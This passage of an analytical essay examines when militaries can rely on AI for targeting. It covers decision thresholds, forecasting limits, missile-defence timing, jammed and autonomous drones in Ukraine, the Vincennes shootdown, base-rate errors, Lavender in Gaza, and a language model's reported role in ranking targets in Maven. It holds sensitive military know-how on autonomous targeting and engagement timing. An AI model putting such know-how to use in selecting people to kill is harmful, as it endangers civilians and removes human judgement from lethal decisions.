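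The theory risks becoming circular, because anyone can conclude from a system's success that its setting must have been stable enough. The eight conditions are more useful, since a project team can check them before building anything. American forces struck 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war, which makes Lindsay's remark that war at machine speed is ten years away "and it always will be" seem harder to defend.

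### The ratio that data do not supply

The two officers in the valley disagreed about firing because they weighed the possible errors differently. For any choice between acting and holding back, the same rule is to act when the probability that acting is right exceeds *C*₁ / (*C*₁ + *C*₂), where *C*₁ is how bad it is to act wrongly and *C*₂ is how bad it is to hold back wrongly. If acting wrongly is nine times as bad, the threshold is 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9. If the two errors are equally bad, it is 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5. An army would spare a vehicle scored at 0.7 under the first threshold and destroy it under the second.

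Data can help estimate the harm from holding fire and the harm from firing. Records may show how many missiles a launcher usually fires before someone finds it, and a map may show how many people live beside the road. But records can't establish how many soldiers' lives an army should risk to avoid killing one of those people. Staff could infer a ratio from past decisions. Officers who fired whenever the score passed 0.8, for example, in effect weighed the two harms at 4 to 1. That ratio would reflect what the officers did, including when they were exhausted, and a government might well want them to decide differently in future.

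Civilian users of predictive software have the same problem and mostly haven't solved it. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) finds no consensus, for most of the systems it discusses, on acceptable accuracy or on how to weigh false alarms against misses.

Whether a model is accurate enough depends on the action its prediction would trigger. Suppose a drone could fly lower for another look, and missing a launcher would be 49 times as bad as a wasted look. The threshold for taking the look is then a 1 / 50, or 0.02, probability that a launcher is there. A classifier far too unreliable to direct a missile could therefore be good enough to direct a camera.

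Better predictions reduce the room for disagreement. At a probability of 0.999, only an officer who considers a wrongful strike more than 999 times as bad as a missed launcher would hold fire. But the score must be a true probability in the place where the army uses it. Wang and colleagues describe the Public Safety Assessment, which American courts use to help decide whether to detain defendants before trial. Its developers drew on 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions. In some of the places that adopted it, violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in those cases, and the risk thresholds led courts to detain too many people. A classifier will likewise overstate the probability of a launcher if launchers are much rarer in the valley than in its training data.

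### How well can anyone predict people and wars?

A good enough model can find a launcher in a picture because the launcher's shape is there, but a file on a person may contain nothing that determines what the person will do next. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, tested how well people's life outcomes can be predicted from data about them.

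A prediction competition used data from the Fragile Families study, which followed children born in large American cities around 2000. Entrants received 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, covering the years from the child's birth to age nine. For half the families, they also received six outcomes at age 15, such as the child's school grades and whether the household had been evicted. They had to predict the same outcomes for families whose results the organisers held back, and 160 teams submitted valid entries.

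The organisers scored the entries with a version of *R*², which is 0 for guessing the average every time and 1 for perfect prediction. The best entries reached about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means the typical error is roughly a tenth smaller than it would be from guessing the average, and 0.05 means it is less than 3 per cent smaller. A simple model with four variables chosen by an expert did nearly as well as the winners and better than many other teams.

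The teams used very different techniques, yet their predictions were closer to one another than to the truth, and they failed on the same families, usually those with unusual outcomes. This suggests that the data lacked the information needed to predict those outcomes, and that a better algorithm would not have helped. An army trying to predict which villagers will join an insurgency is also looking for unusual people. Salganik and colleagues caution that they studied only one dataset and six outcomes, and 4,242 families is a small sample for machine learning. The competition also took place in 2017, before today's models existed.

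Wars tend to continue, so a model that predicts that next month will resemble this month will often be right, but it will fail when a new war starts. The conflict-forecasting project ViEWS therefore ran a competition to predict *changes* in the number of deaths. Hegre, Vesco and Colaresi (2022), in *Lessons from an escalation prediction competition*, report entries from 15 teams. The teams made monthly forecasts for African countries and for small squares on the map of Africa. The forecasts covered a past period that the organisers had held back and October 2020 to March 2021, which was still in the future.

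*United they stand* (Vesco, Hegre and colleagues, 2022) found that a simple combination of the entries in a prediction competition predicted better than the average single model. But according to the Peace Research Institute Oslo's *The Results of a Prediction Competition Suggest the Fog of War Can Be Partially Lifted*, even sophisticated models still miss sudden escalation and the spread of fighting to distant regions.

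*The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024) describes a later round that asked for a range of possible death tolls with their probabilities instead of a single number. *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024), one of the entries, explains that forecasts were due by the end of June 2024 and covered the twelve months that followed. PRIO says the format changed because a government may want to know not only that a country will probably see about ten deaths next month, but also that there is a small chance of 1,000. By the threshold rule, that small chance could justify moving food and medicine into the area, since a wasted delivery costs little, but it would not justify a preventive attack.

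### Predictions that change what happens

Even an accurate forecast may be a poor guide to action. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues compare some policy decisions to deciding whether to carry an umbrella, where a forecast is enough because the umbrella doesn't affect the rain. They think such problems are common, but Wang and colleagues report finding none in which people could choose the best action without also knowing its effects. Judges, for example, may set higher bail for defendants with high risk scores, and higher bail can itself make reoffending more likely.

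Military decisions usually affect the outcomes that an algorithm is trying to predict. If an army raids the villages that its software rates as hostile, some of the villagers may turn against it, and the next month's data will seem to confirm the rating. Past precautions can also distort a model's predictions. One hospital model rated patients with asthma as lower-risk because doctors had been sending them to intensive care. A model trained on convoy records might similarly rate the most heavily guarded road as safe and recommend withdrawing the guards.

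These flaws are part of a wider critique of what Wang and colleagues call predictive optimisation, which means using machine learning to predict what will happen to individuals and making decisions about them based on those predictions. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples, and studied eight closely, including tools for bail, hiring, lending and child protection. They checked each of the eight for seven flaws and report at least partial evidence of every flaw in every system. The bail tool COMPAS, which uses 137 facts about a defendant, was no more accurate than people with little or no legal expertise and hardly more accurate than a formula using two facts.

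A program that rates individuals as future threats fits Wang and colleagues' definition, but one that recognises vehicles does not, because it identifies an object in the present. Their method has two weaknesses: they count circumstantial evidence, and showing that a tool is flawed does not show that officials decide better without it. In the 2023 draft, they called such systems "presumptively illegitimate", but in the abstract of the version published in 2024, they wrote instead that the approach fails on its own terms. Despite these weaknesses, their proposal that anyone who wants to use such a system should have to show that it avoids the known flaws seems reasonable for an army about to act on threat ratings.

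People who know about a prediction may also try to change it. Wang and colleagues mention a proposal to allocate kidneys by how long each patient would live after a transplant. It would have rewarded patients whose kidneys failed young, weakening the incentive for people to look after their kidneys. An enemy has far stronger reasons to manipulate a score. Lindsay expects the enemies of an AI-equipped army to corrupt its data and shift the fighting to places and methods its models weren't trained on.

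People fall for deception too. In August 2022 the Washington Post reported that Ukraine's wooden copies of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. But a trick that fools one copy of a classifier will probably fool every other copy until engineers retrain it, whereas a dozen human analysts may each look for something different.

### Disputed goals and missing feedback

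Some decisions are hard to automate because people disagree about what would count as success. In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), the design theorist Horst Rittel and the urban planner Melvin Webber called such problems "wicked", in contrast to "tame" ones such as a chess position. A wicked problem has no definitive formulation, because each way of describing it favours some solutions. Its solutions are better or worse rather than true or false. Planners have no test for when they have finished, and every attempt changes the situation, so they can't go back and try again.

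Finding the shortest safe route for a fuel convoy is a tame problem, but deciding what to do about the valley is closer to a wicked one because people disagree about the goal. One officer wants to stop the missiles, another wants the villagers to support the government, and a minister wants a ceasefire before winter. An optimising program needs a score to maximise, and whoever writes the score chooses among these three goals. People also struggle with wicked problems, and Rittel and Webber's term can become an excuse not to analyse them. Most wicked problems contain tame parts, such as the convoy's route, that software may handle well.

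Missing feedback is a more practical obstacle. Lenders never find out whether the people they turned away would have repaid. Wang and colleagues note this problem at the company Upstart, whose model learned only from people who had received loans. Targeting software creates the same gap if analysts look closely only at the vehicles it ranks highly. Nobody records the launchers it missed, so the system seems more accurate than it is. An army could reduce the gap by having analysts inspect a random sample of the low-scoring vehicles. It is harder to find out whether a strike served its purpose. Lindsay observes that military organisations tend to measure their own performance instead, such as the number of targets they hit.

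### Does the line between prediction and judgement hold?

Much of Goldfarb and Lindsay's account depends on prediction and judgement staying separate in practice. The strategic studies scholar James Johnson (2022) argues that the line between the machine's analysis and the human's decision will become increasingly blurred. In an essay for CSIS, an American think tank, he describes how this could happen as officers under stress hand more of the thinking to the machine and commanders come to regard its recommendations as authoritative. He concedes that training and simulations could put barriers between the two functions, but he expects bureaucratic inertia, political pressure and the race to adopt AI first to weaken those barriers.

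A model that estimates the probability that someone is a "legitimate target" learns from examples labelled by people, who had to decide whether, for example, a man carrying ammunition for his cousin belonged in that category. The estimate an officer sees looks like a measurement but already includes contested judgements.

Johnson's objection seriously weakens the idea that an army can settle the matter by giving prediction to machines and keeping judgement for people. It weakens the distinction between prediction and judgement less, because people still need that distinction to find the judgement hidden in the label or in the cut-off on the screen. An army can also preserve some of the distinction in how it designs the software. A display that shows "long vehicle with launch tubes, probability 0.7" leaves the officer more to decide than one that shows "valid target".

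### Models that forecast and advise

Recent language models are a harder test of Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument. When they wrote it, few officers had used a program that could draft three courses of action, set out the risks of each and argue for one of them. Such advice could be good even though it may technically be a statistical prediction of text.

AI forecasting has improved quickly. In 2024 Danny Halawi and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, tested a system in which language models searched the news and estimated the probability of future events. They measured its accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the estimated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). Lower scores are better, and answering 50 per cent every time scores 0.25. The system scored 0.179, while the combined forecasts of people on prediction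 websites scored 0.149. In the summer of 2025 a system from the British start-up Mantic came eighth in the Metaculus Cup, a public forecasting tournament with several hundred entrants, and in 2026 an AI system won the Cup.

That win shows that machines can forecast at least some political events. Sceptics had already begun to concede part of this. Brenner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, expects AI to improve short-term political forecasting, although he thinks it cannot be relied on for judgement and will not end strategic surprise. If a system has a long record of forecasting better than people on questions such as whether a ceasefire will last until June, headquarters staff need a good reason to prefer their own estimate.

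Tournament questions, however, are unusually well suited to forecasting. Organisers word them precisely and announce the answers within months, so forecasters get feedback that is often missing in war. Few of the questions concern someone who is hiding a plan from the forecaster. The final score is also an average, so an entrant can win despite missing the most important surprise. Human experts have trouble with surprises too. According to The National Interest, almost everyone overestimated Russia and underestimated Ukraine in 2022.

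Wang and colleagues distinguish models that predict outcomes from models trained on people's past decisions. The second kind is more consistent than the people it imitates but keeps their other faults. A language model can go further and draft the judgement itself, for example by proposing a cost ratio of 9 to 1 for the valley and giving reasons. Its proposal could be more careful than a tired officer's. Researchers have begun to use wargames to test how sound such advice is in a crisis.

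Software can plainly produce a sensible ranking of harms, so Goldfarb and Lindsay's claim that AI cannot replace judgement is too strong if it denies this. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that a model's ratio between harms is a suggestion about what an army should value, and becomes the army's policy only when someone entitled to set that policy adopts it or lets the software apply it without further approval.

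### Which limits could better models remove?

Better models should make the shortage of data less of a problem for recognition tasks. A broadly trained model may need only a few pictures of a new launcher where older classifiers needed thousands, and may cope better with forests after training mostly on deserts. Models that follow instructions more intelligently could also take over some judgements that nobody can write down as a rule, as an experienced assistant does after learning what a particular commander would want. Some of the planning work that Goldfarb and Lindsay assign to humans and machines together might then need much less human attention.

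How much a better algorithm helps against an enemy depends on how the enemy adapts. A classifier that can detect this year's decoys gives the enemy a reason to build better ones, perhaps with the help of a similar model, so a test against this year's decoys is a poor guide to how well the classifier will work next year.

Decisions about rare political events are even harder to hand to an algorithm. Nobody has data on how leaders behave in a nuclear war between two nuclear-armed states, and Johnson notes that a model would have to learn from simulations. A simulated crisis depends on its designers' assumptions about when a leader would back down. A more powerful model could explore many more of these crises, and do it faster, but it still wouldn't learn whether the assumptions were right.

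Other limits lie outside the model. Learning whether raids make a village more hostile requires comparing raided villages with ones the army left alone, and learning whether a strike hit a launcher may require someone to visit the wreck. An army could do more of both without new software. Choosing between fewer missiles and an earlier ceasefire requires no further prediction once the likely results of each are known.

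## When do speed and numbers justify letting a machine decide?

The best case for delegation remains the defense of a warship under missile attack, where the crew has only seconds to act and agrees on the goal. Navies let machines fire in this situation decades before people began to worry about image classifiers. A government choosing between fewer missiles and an earlier ceasefire, by contrast, can take weeks to decide.

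### Seconds to impact

Anti-ship missiles often fly a few metres above the waves, where the curve of the Earth hides them from radar. A radar mounted 15 metres above the sea can first detect a missile flying at 5 metres from about 25 km away. The time to impact is the distance divided by the speed:

25,000 m / 300 m/s ≈ 83 seconds;

25,000 m / 900 m/s ≈ 28 seconds.

A ship's crew can use only part of an incoming missile's flight time to decide whether to fire. Suppose the radar detects a missile 25 km away and needs 5 seconds to confirm that it is following a real object. The crew want to stop the missile at least 5 km from the ship, and their interceptor takes 7 seconds to fly that far. A missile that covers the 20 km to the meeting point in 67 seconds leaves them about 55 seconds to identify it and decide. One that takes about 22 seconds leaves them about 10. If four of the faster missiles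 arrive together, one officer has about two and a half seconds for each.

Short-range guns leave even less time. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on American warships, reaches only a couple of miles, and Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS* puts the speed of many supersonic missiles at half a mile to a mile per second. Such a missile crosses the gun's range in two to four seconds. According to the US Navy, Phalanx can search for targets, evaluate and track them, fire, and check the result by itself. *Last line of defense*, a page by the gun's manufacturer, RTX, credits it with destroying a Houthi cruise missile seconds before it would have hit the USS Gravely, which had more than 300 sailors aboard. Requiring an officer to approve each burst would make a gun like this almost useless.

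### Why navies accept it

Phalanx entered service around 1980 and has caused little of the controversy that surrounds newer autonomous weapons. One reason is that its main targets are easy to define, since hardly anything civilian flies towards a warship at wave height and several hundred metres per second. The gun also covers only a small area around the ship. The crew switch on the automatic mode when they expect an attack, so a person who knows the surroundings has decided to treat anything with that flight profile as a threat during that period.

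The consequences of error also favour firing. If letting a missile through is 99 times as bad as firing at nothing, the gun should fire when the probability that a missile is coming is at least 1 / (1 + 99), or 0.01. The threshold rises when friendly aircraft are nearby, because a mistaken shot could hit one, as happened in the Patriot shootdowns of 2003.

The case for letting a machine decide changes when the list of targets grows. The current version of Phalanx can engage helicopters, drones and small boats, and RTX says its control stations let operators see and identify a target before firing. Fishermen use small boats too, so a human check is worth more there, and a boat is slow enough to allow one. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, in *Robots and Respect*, separates automatic systems such as Phalanx from more complex machines whose behaviour may leave people guessing at its "reasons".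 The long record of missile defence is a good precedent for other fast systems with narrow targets, but it is weak evidence about a drone that searches a town.

### How jamming pushes decisions onto the drone

In Ukraine, armies have moved decisions onto the weapon more because radio links fail than because operators lack time. A pilot usually steers a small attack drone by watching video from its camera, and both armies jam the signals. One remedy is "target lock", in which the operator finds a target and marks it on the screen, and software then follows that patch of the image and steers towards it even if the link fails. An operator quoted in *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* said he could not have hit a tank without this help. Ukrainian units began using such guidance on a large scale in short-range drones in 2025 and in longer-range ones in 2026, according to the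 newsletter Trench Art.

Target lock delegates little to the machine, because a person has already chosen the target. But once the link fails, the operator can't call off the attack, and this matters more the farther the drone still has to fly. A drone flying at 30 metres per second covers the last 300 metres in 10 seconds. If jamming begins 3 km out, the drone flies without contact for 100 seconds, and its camera may not yet have shown the operator a target to mark. In that case, the unit can give up, send the drone to fixed coordinates, or let the software look for a target. The third option makes the drone an autonomous weapon, and becomes more attractive as jamming improves.

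A shortage of people also adds pressure to let machines decide. Drone pilots are prime targets, and Ukraine's smaller army would like one person to control many drones. Even so, Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former pilot who now analyses lessons for a Ukrainian drone regiment, said battlefield systems still largely have a human in the loop. The news agency UNIAN relayed his account in *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*.

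### Which drones have chosen their own targets?

The best-documented case is a Russian attack on the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. A small Molniya drone heading for a petrol station crashed into a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Ukrainian investigators and drone experts concluded that people had programmed the drone to fly to that station, and that its software then picked the exact target, probably propane tanks (Kramer, 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*).

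The investigators found no antennas on the drones, so nobody could have steered them by radio. Each carried a camera and a small commercial Nvidia computer, whose make Nvidia confirmed from photographs. The computer was unencrypted and held pictures of the terrain and code that, according to Ukrainian officials, listed the kinds of object to attack. Those officials are the only source for the account of the code, and they have an interest in the story. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) also points out that the published photographs show two other drones, not the one that killed. The drones still seem most likely to have been autonomous, but the headline's "entirely" overstates this, since people chose the petrol station and left only the choice of object to the machine.

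A second Russian drone, the V2U, has probably flown combat missions autonomously. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* bases this on the drone's lack of control links, its onboard computer, and behaviour that Ukrainian forces observed, such as selecting its own targets.

Other claims come mainly from people who build the drones. The Russian company ZALA Aero says its Lancet drone hit fast Ukrainian boats, which suggested that the drone guided itself in the final approach. Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage told CSIS that the flight path looked more like a human pilot's. Another Russian company, Kronshtadt, has promoted coordinated swarms since 2021, but CSIS found no evidence that anyone has used them in combat. On the Ukrainian side, the developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy claims that in mid-2024 ten drones switched to a "Terminator mode"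 near Chasiv Yar, cut their communications, and found and killed Russian soldiers. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed this. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has acknowledged tests of self-targeting drones in occupied Crimea.

Some manufacturers make more modest claims. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged, and that an operator always orders the strike. He thinks it would work better in a large offensive, when vehicles have to leave cover. His company would profit from claiming more, so his admission deserves some weight. Onboard target selection has been used outside the laboratory, but most of the public evidence for it comes from trials and a few attacks,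 and ordinary use still seems to be target lock.

### A soldier without fear or revenge

The moral case for delegation would hold even if humans had plenty of time to decide. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, argues that autonomous robots could eventually obey the law of war better than soldiers do. He doesn't claim the robots would be perfect, but he considers soldiers' actual conduct bad enough that a flawed machine could improve on it.

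Arkin cites a 2006 survey of American soldiers and marines in Iraq by the Army Surgeon General's office. About a tenth reported mistreating civilians, and 17 per cent agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Those with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to report mistreatment. Mistreatment included needlessly damaging property and kicking someone, so the survey doesn't measure unlawful killing. But it supports Arkin's view that anger makes soldiers behave worse, and a robot need not have anger.

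His argument about fear is stronger. When a car speeds towards a checkpoint, a soldier who waits to be sure may die, but a robot can wait because it has no life to lose. Under the threshold rule, if shooting an innocent driver is as bad as letting a bomber kill the soldiers, they should fire when the probability that the driver is a bomber is above 0.5. If only a robot stands at the checkpoint, and losing it is a hundredth as bad, the threshold rises to 1 / (1 + 0.01), or about 0.99, which would save many innocent drivers.

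Much of that benefit, however, comes from taking the soldier away from the checkpoint, and an operator steering the robot from a safe distance could wait just as long. Arkin doubts that remote operators solve the problem, because distance can make killing feel unreal. Whether software would do better depends on problems he lists as unsolved, above all telling combatants from civilians, and he describes his design as preliminary.

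Arkin's argument also leaves out the people who give the machine its orders. The drones in Zaporizhzhia felt no anger, and according to Ukrainian officials they carried software trained to find propane tanks at petrol stations. Arkin himself lists punishing a population and helping the war effort among the reasons armies kill civilians, and leaders can act on either without anger. A soldier might refuse such an order. In S. L. A. Marshall's study, only 15 per cent of the infantrymen interviewed had fired at the enemy, which Arkin counts as a human failing. Historians have since questioned Marshall's figures, but if soldiers are reluctant to kill, autonomous weapons would remove that restraint as well as the fear.

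Kramer reports a narrower version of the argument, which compares smart weapons with dumb ones instead of with soldiers. An artillery shell lands where the gunners aimed it, even if a bus has since pulled up there. A weapon that could recognise the bus and turn away would be an improvement, though an imperfect one. This supports letting software call off an attack that a person has ordered. If it does so wrongly, the result is usually a missed target.

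### Seven minutes on the USS Vincennes

Arkin's example of human failure is the shooting down of an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf by the American cruiser USS Vincennes on 3 July 1988. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* that all 290 people aboard died. The ship's new Aegis system combined radar data and displayed aircraft to the crew. Its sensor data were accurate, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, misread or ignored them.

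The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructed the error from the ship's data tapes. Iran Air Flight 655 took off from an airfield that military aircraft also used. A sailor checking its identification signal received a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The code may have come from another aircraft on the ground, because the sailor had to manually move the area being checked as the airliner flew on. The code never appeared again, but the crew kept treating the airliner as a fighter.

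In about the last half-minute before the captain decided to fire, a petty officer repeatedly reported, eventually shouting, that the airliner was descending towards the ship. His own display would have shown it climbing, and it was above 13,000 feet and still climbing when the captain gave the order. The officer advising the captain could have checked the altitude on his own console, but relied on the report. Medical experts suggested "scenario fulfilment" as an explanation, in which people under stress reject information that conflicts with what they expect.

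A program that read the altitude directly would not have made this mistake, but it might still have fired. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the altitude report probably had not settled the decision, although General George Crist, who headed the regional command, thought it might have been pivotal. Crowe stressed that the aircraft had come from a military airfield, was closing on the ship and did not answer warnings. Crews also had standing guidance to treat unidentified contacts from Iran as presumed enemies. A program that applied this guidance to the same facts could have killed the same passengers, even though it would not have panicked.

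The machine's design also contributed. The large screens did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and Crowe recommended adding this. *The Vicennes incident* explores the possibility that the crew confused the computer's track number for the airliner with that of another aircraft, in which case someone could have read a correct altitude for the wrong plane. The case is good evidence for software that warns the crew when a spoken report contradicts the sensors, but weaker evidence for letting software fire.

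The captain made his decision seven minutes and five seconds after the first detection. He had heard of the threat about four minutes before he decided, and by the end he had less than a minute left. He had permission to fire at 20 miles but waited because the ship had detected no radar emissions consistent with an attack. The delay could have saved the airliner if anyone had taken a few seconds to check its altitude.

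### The argument from competition

Many officials would accept most of these doubts and still want to delegate, because they expect their enemies to do so. If both sides have similar weapons and one waits for human approval, the other fires first. If officers must approve every shot, an enemy can also send more drones than they can review. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) quotes a British defence official, whose ministry was reviewing its rules, as saying that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop." Refusing to delegate could then get a country's own soldiers and civilians killed, which is a serious moral consideration.

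Speed justifies letting a machine decide only if speed determines who wins the fight, human approval is what slows it, and the machine decides well enough to make use of the time saved. Missile defence meets all three conditions. An enemy's willingness to delegate decisions to machines isn't evidence that any of them holds. An army whose software misses most camouflaged vehicles won't win by attacking sooner, and it may hit its own troops.

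Whether people can keep up with a large attack depends partly on staffing. Suppose a hundred drones approach over five minutes and an officer needs 15 seconds to check each one. Checking them all takes 1,500 seconds, so five officers could do it in the 300 seconds available. A thousand drones would require fifty officers, which few units have. Officers could instead approve firing on a whole group after confirming that it is a drone attack and that the airspace is clear of other traffic. They would give up some control over individual shots, but a person would still be responsible for judging the situation.

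### Which decisions are really decided by seconds?

Incoming missiles, shells and drones leave only seconds to decide, and close air combat may too. A mobile missile launcher is a harder case. If it takes 50 minutes to find and track, 5 to approve the strike and 5 for the weapon to arrive, automating the approval shortens the process by only a twelfth. But if the launcher appears, fires and drives off within ten minutes, those five minutes matter a great deal. Commanders can prepare for this by setting conditions for a strike in advance, such as that the launcher is in an area they know to be empty of civilians.

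Many of the Iran war's 1,000 first-day targets were fixed sites that staff could have checked weeks earlier. The school in Minab had been open for several years and had its own website. One officer checking all 1,000 targets within 24 hours would have had 86 seconds for each, but a hundred officers working eight hours apiece would have had 48 minutes. There may be good reasons, such as surprise, to strike many places on the first day, but surprise limits the time between the strikes more than the time spent preparing them. The shortage of checkers was also partly the Pentagon's choice. Military Times, citing Politico, reports that the regional command's team for assessing civilian casualties had been reduced from ten people to one.

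Jammed drones don't fit neatly into this division, because their operators may have minutes to decide but no way of sending the decision. One solution is to let the drone select its own target. Some Ukrainian drones instead use a fibre-optic cable, which can't be jammed but limits their range. The case for delegation is strongest where no such alternative exists and the area holds little besides military equipment, so Zaporizhzhia, a city full of civilians, was a bad place for it.

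### When two fast systems meet

Competition can also leave both sides worse off. Each may gain by automating regardless of what the other does, yet both may prefer that neither did. Agreeing to hold back is difficult because an army can turn a supervised drone into an unsupervised one with a software update that outsiders can't see. McAuliffe (2026) worries in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* that battlefield incentives will remove humans from targeting completely.

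Small Wars Journal warns of a battlefield "flash crash" like the one on 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged within minutes and then largely recovered. Automated trading programs had been reacting to one another's sales. A five-second pause in one important futures market helped stop the fall, and exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades.

Something similar could happen between two navies. One navy's unmanned aircraft turns towards the other's ship, and the ship's software classifies the turn as an attack and shoots the aircraft down. The first navy's software treats the shot as the start of a battle and fires at the ship, which fires back. Both programs may have followed rules that their own admirals approved. Neither navy could have tested how the two programs interact, because each keeps its software secret. There is no public record of two military systems doing this, and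 markets are an imperfect guide to war, but it could happen without either program malfunctioning. Unlike trades on an exchange, the losses could not be cancelled afterwards.

The risk depends heavily on what the fast system may shoot at. Two ships with Phalanx guns could face each other for weeks without either gun starting a fight, because each gun fires only at what comes close to its own ship. The danger grows when software may also attack whoever launched an incoming missile. A navy could let software destroy the missile, since there are about ten seconds to do so, but require a person to approve firing back. Waiting for approval might give the enemy time to fire a second salvo, but it would also give the two captains a chance to find out whether the first was a mistake.

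## How reliable are algorithms at identifying targets?

Software that searches a city for fighters can usually be right about any one person and still produce a list of suspected fighters who are mostly civilians, because nearly everyone it examines is a civilian. Identifying missiles is easier for a ship's gun, which can treat almost anything that flies at it low and fast as a missile because hardly anything else flies that way.

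### Why 90 per cent accuracy can mean 16 per cent

Suppose a territory has 1,000,000 adults, of whom 20,000 are fighters. The base rate, here the share of adults who are fighters, is 2 per cent. An army runs a classifier that correctly classifies 90 per cent of fighters and 90 per cent of everyone else.

| | Fighters | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18,000 | 98,000 |
| Not flagged | 2,000 | 882,000 |
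| Total | 20,000 | 980,000 |

The classifier flags 116,000 people, and only 18,000 of them, about 16 per cent, are fighters. In general, if *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of fighters the classifier flags and *f* the share of others it wrongly flags, then

share of flagged people who are fighters = *b* × *s* / (*b* × *s* + (1 − *b*) × *f*).

When *b* is small, the result depends mostly on *f*. If the classifier identifies 99 per cent of non-fighters correctly instead of 90, it wrongly flags 9,800 people, and the share of fighters on the list rises to 18,000 / 27,800, or about 65 per cent. Catching every fighter while wrongly flagging 10 per cent of non-fighters would raise the share only from 16 to 17 per cent. The classifier would have to identify about 99.8 per cent of non-fighters correctly for nine in ten people on the list to be fighters.

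A single accuracy figure hides all this. A program that flagged nobody would be right about 98 per cent of the adults in the example. The Strategist's *Before applying AI to war, we'd better think about its limitations* (2024) estimates that a good developer might reach 95 per cent accuracy in a civilian test, and asks whether that is enough for decisions about life and death. If a program were right about 95 per cent of the fighters in the example and 95 per cent of everyone else, about 28 per cent of the people it flagged would be fighters. It would also misidentify some people more often than others. The Strategist's example is a farmer digging a drainage ditch, who can look like a soldier digging a trench.

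The same classifier does much better where fighters are common. If half the people in an area are fighters, 90 per cent of those it flags will be fighters. A test on a front line is therefore a poor guide to how it will perform in a city, where fighters are rarer.

A second test can also improve the list. If it too were 90 per cent right about both groups, it would keep 16,200 of the flagged fighters and 9,800 of the others, raising the share of fighters on the list to 62 per cent. But this works only if the two tests make unrelated mistakes. If both rely on the same phone records, the second will mostly repeat the errors of the first.

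### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. His account relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said the system had learned the characteristics of known members and used data from mass surveillance of Gaza to give almost every resident a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant.

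Abraham also cites a book by a commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. The book suggests features that such a system might use, including being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and frequently changing phones or addresses. These may be useful signs in peacetime, but most of Gaza's civilians also changed address after the bombing began.

According to the officers, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people at its peak. About two weeks into the war, staff checked several hundred of the people it had marked and found that about 90 per cent were linked to Hamas. The army then approved wide use of the lists. The widely quoted 10 per cent error is therefore the share of flagged people who were flagged wrongly, which statisticians call the false discovery rate. The 98,000 mistakes in the example above came from a 10 per cent false positive rate, which is the share of civilians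 wrongly flagged.

The distinction changes the numbers enormously. Ten per cent of the 37,000 people flagged is 3,700, roughly a third of one per cent of Gaza's adults, who numbered a little over a million. Critics who apply the base-rate calculation to Lavender's 10 per cent count the base rate twice, because a check of flagged people already includes it. But 3,700 people wrongly marked for possible attack is still appalling, and the officers described a review of each name too brief to have caught many of them.

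The 10 per cent figure may also be too low, depending on what counted as a correct answer. Hamas governed Gaza and employed police and civil servants as well as fighters, and one officer said the training data had included employees of its internal security ministry. A check for links to Hamas could count such people as correctly identified even if they had never fought. The figure also applies only to the cut-off score the army was using at the time. The officers said the army changed the cut-off, and lowering it adds people whose identification is less certain. Sampling error matters less, because with 300 people checked it would be about three percentage points either way.

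The Israeli military rejected the account. It said it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said analysts must examine each target independently. Some of the disagreement may be about wording, since a database that ranks people by likely membership could fit both descriptions. The Guardian later reported on a 2023 talk in which an Israeli intelligence colonel described using machine learning to find unknown members of a group from known ones. The talk makes the denial harder to accept, but it doesn't confirm the 37,000 or the 10 per cent, for which the officers remain the only source.

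### How Maven works

The American system Maven combines computer vision software with a display called the Maven Smart System. Developers trained the computer vision software on large amounts of drone video and other imagery to detect vehicles, people and buildings. Palantir built the display after Google left the project in 2018. It brings together more than 150 kinds of data, including satellite images, radar and intelligence reports.

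Since late 2024 the display has also included Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* explains that commanders can ask the system to list targets of one type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. After an attack, it can review the damage reports and propose new targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war, but according to The New York Times (2026), Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers.

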